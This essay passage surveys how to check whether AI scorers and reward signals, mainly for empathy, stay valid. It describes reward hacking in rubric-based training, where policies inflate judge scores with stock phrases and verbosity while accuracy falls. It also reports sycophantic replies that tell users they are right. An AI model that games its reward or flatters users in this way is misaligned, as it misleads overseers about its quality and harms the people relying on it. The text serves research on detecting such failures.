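Failures like Judge B's happen in practice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Some benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed with each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. Rankings on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Weak agreement between two tests of "bias" doesn't prove that either is invalid, because the word covers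 several things. But BBQ is often the only bias test companies report for new commercial models, and it may mostly measure reasoning.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two automated measures can agree because they share a method. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behavior, including habits such as adding disclaimers, and then collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

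People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched the human ratings (0.09). The self-reports matched the judges' ratings on one of the five qualities, responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user). That correlation was 0.53, compared with only 0.18 between self-reports and people's ratings of the same quality. A developer who had checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked.

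The finding is tentative because the other four qualities did not show the same pattern and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for multiple tests. The human ratings were also noisy, although correcting for noise raised their correlation with the self-reports only to 0.26. The self-reports and the judges' ratings still matched after controlling for length and formatting, so they had something less obvious in common. Length did matter for ratings of verbosity, where the judges' ratings correlated 0.87 with word count and people's correlated 0.44, perhaps because people don't mind a long answer if they wanted one.

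People and models can also make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the raters took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

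Pita's remedy is to make it possible to check how the scorer reaches each score. The researcher uses theory to split the construct into yes-or-no questions, and the model answers each one and quotes the words that support its answer. An explicit formula, fitted to human labels, then combines the answers. For empathy, one question might be whether the reply names a feeling, and another whether the post supports that guess. If the formula puts nearly all its weight on the first question, the scorer is detecting markers, even if it agrees closely with raters.

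This would be a useful check, but Pita's paper is an argument with no new data. The important question, whether the post supports the guess, is hard because the scorer still needs a model to answer it. If raters reward stock phrases, the resulting formula could reward them too, though a researcher could at least see the odd weights and ask why.

### Scoring each checkpoint with a separate instrument

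During training, the developer can save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and score each one with an instrument that is not used to compute the reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compared two judges' scores while training Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a different medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by 22 points.

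Yang and colleagues focus on the direction of the two curves rather than the size of the gap, since Claude's scores might be lower simply because it is a harsher judge. Constant harshness would lower Claude's whole curve by the same amount, but it couldn't make that curve turn down while the other went up.

The separate score also helped them compare training methods. They tried leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. On science questions, the training reward late in the run was between 95% and 96% with or without this change, but Claude's score was 50% without it and 57% with it.

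The judge is the main cost. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when a panel of three strong judges scored the policy highest. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric is good.

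#### An instrument with the same faults

The blind spot is easiest to see with a simple model of a judge's score from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking happens when the reward rises because the training judge overrates replies more, without the replies getting better. A second judge can miss this if it also overrates them more. Suppose training lowers the true quality of replies by 2 points but adds stock phrases that the training judge overrates by 10, so the reward rises by 8. If a second judge overrates the same phrases by 5, its score rises by 3, and the developer wrongly concludes that the policy has improved. So when the reward rises, a falling second score is stronger evidence of reward hacking than a rising one is of real improvement.

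Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with the original model's. With the training rubric, these three models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they chose the original model's on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much more long-winded. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

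The judges without the rubric were also language models and could have been wrong, but using different models with the same rubric clearly did not provide an independent check. EPITOME also gives points only for what a reply contains, so an LLM judge applying it to a policy trained on the EPITOME classifier would share most of the classifier's faults. This would be only slightly better than evaluating with the classifier itself, as PARTNER's developers did. Shi and colleagues trained their empathy evaluators on several kinds of text because scorers trained on one dataset tend to depend on its format and rating scale. Training on varied text makes an evaluator more independent of any one reward, as long as the people who labeled the texts didn't all favor the same phrases.

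Training on a rubric can improve a policy's scores from judges that never saw the rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the average score from two such judges rose slightly, from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another. These judges had a correct answer to compare each reply with, which an empathy judge usually lacks.

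A separate instrument also loses some of its independence when developers use it to select models. If a developer scores 30 checkpoints with it and keeps the highest-scoring one, this selection weakly optimizes for the instrument, and the winning score will be a little too high.

### Having experts re-rate the best-scoring replies

A policy's highest-scoring replies are the best place to look for a scorer's worst mistakes, because training pushes the policy toward those mistakes. Developers can have experts rate these replies without seeing the scores. But the experts will probably rate them lower than the scorer did even if training hasn't made the scorer less accurate, because the highest noisy scores are partly high by chance. A fair test would also have the experts rate the top replies from before training, then check whether the gap between the scorer's and experts' ratings is larger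 after training.

This is expensive because it takes experts' time, and top-scoring replies are often hard to tell apart. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a study of using language models to make doctors' messages more empathic, found that LLM judges disagreed more when both messages came from a language model, apparently because the messages were so similar in tone. Human experts may have the same difficulty, so mixing in some middling replies would help.

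Experts who see one reply at a time can also miss repetition. *MATE* (2025) identified two main failures of empathy in long conversations between GPT-4o and 29 people in Korea: a formulaic tone and generic validation. "That sounds really hard" can be a good reply once but seem formulaic when the model keeps repeating it. Showing experts a batch of replies from the same policy would make such habits obvious, but it would not help them judge whether a guess about someone's feelings was right.

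### Checking whether the parts still go together

Developers can also compare how the parts of a score correlate before and after training. For example, volunteers who offer a strong interpretation may also tend to ask good questions, because both come from reading the post carefully. If these two qualities become unrelated in the policy's replies, they may no longer have a common cause.

Psychologists have a formal version of this check, called measurement invariance testing, to find out whether a test works the same way for different groups. In each group, the items should group together in the same way, relate equally strongly to the construct, and produce the same scores at the same level of the construct. Lin says researchers need such evidence before they compare people's scores with a language model's, and may need it to compare versions of a model. By that standard, before reporting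 that empathy rose from one checkpoint to the next, a developer should show that the test works the same way for both.

Mahmoud and colleagues' policy shows that a total score can rise while part of it falls. During training, the share of criteria it met for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for being correct or avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The total rose because the criteria for including things had most of the weight.

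This check requires no new scoring, but its results are easy to misread. If nearly every reply earns a 2 for interpretation, the score has almost no variation left to correlate with anything, whether the replies have become better or just repetitive. A policy might also have a good reason to break the human pattern, such as asking a question only when someone's feelings are unclear. And a policy that adds a stock interpretation and a stock question to the same replies would preserve the correlation.

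### Finding out what happens to recipients

The most independent evidence comes from users themselves. A developer could randomly assign them to an early or a late checkpoint, ask whether they felt understood, and follow up with them some weeks later. If the late checkpoint scores much higher on empathy but its users feel no better understood, the higher score is of little use to them.

Such a trial is slow and needs many participants, because a conversation with a chatbot is a small part of most people's lives. Trials with people in distress also carry ethical risks, which is one reason EPITOME relied on outside raters. Few developers could run a trial for every checkpoint, so they would have to use quicker, smaller tests to choose which checkpoints to try.

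Recipients' opinions of a reply can also be misleading. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred and trusted replies that told them they were right, even though those replies made them less willing to apologize. If a trial measured only satisfaction, those replies would appear successful. Researchers should also record what people did afterward, such as whether they made up with the friend they had quarreled with. And because people can feel understood by a reply that gets their feelings wrong, researchers should ask them separately whether the reply described their feelings correctly.
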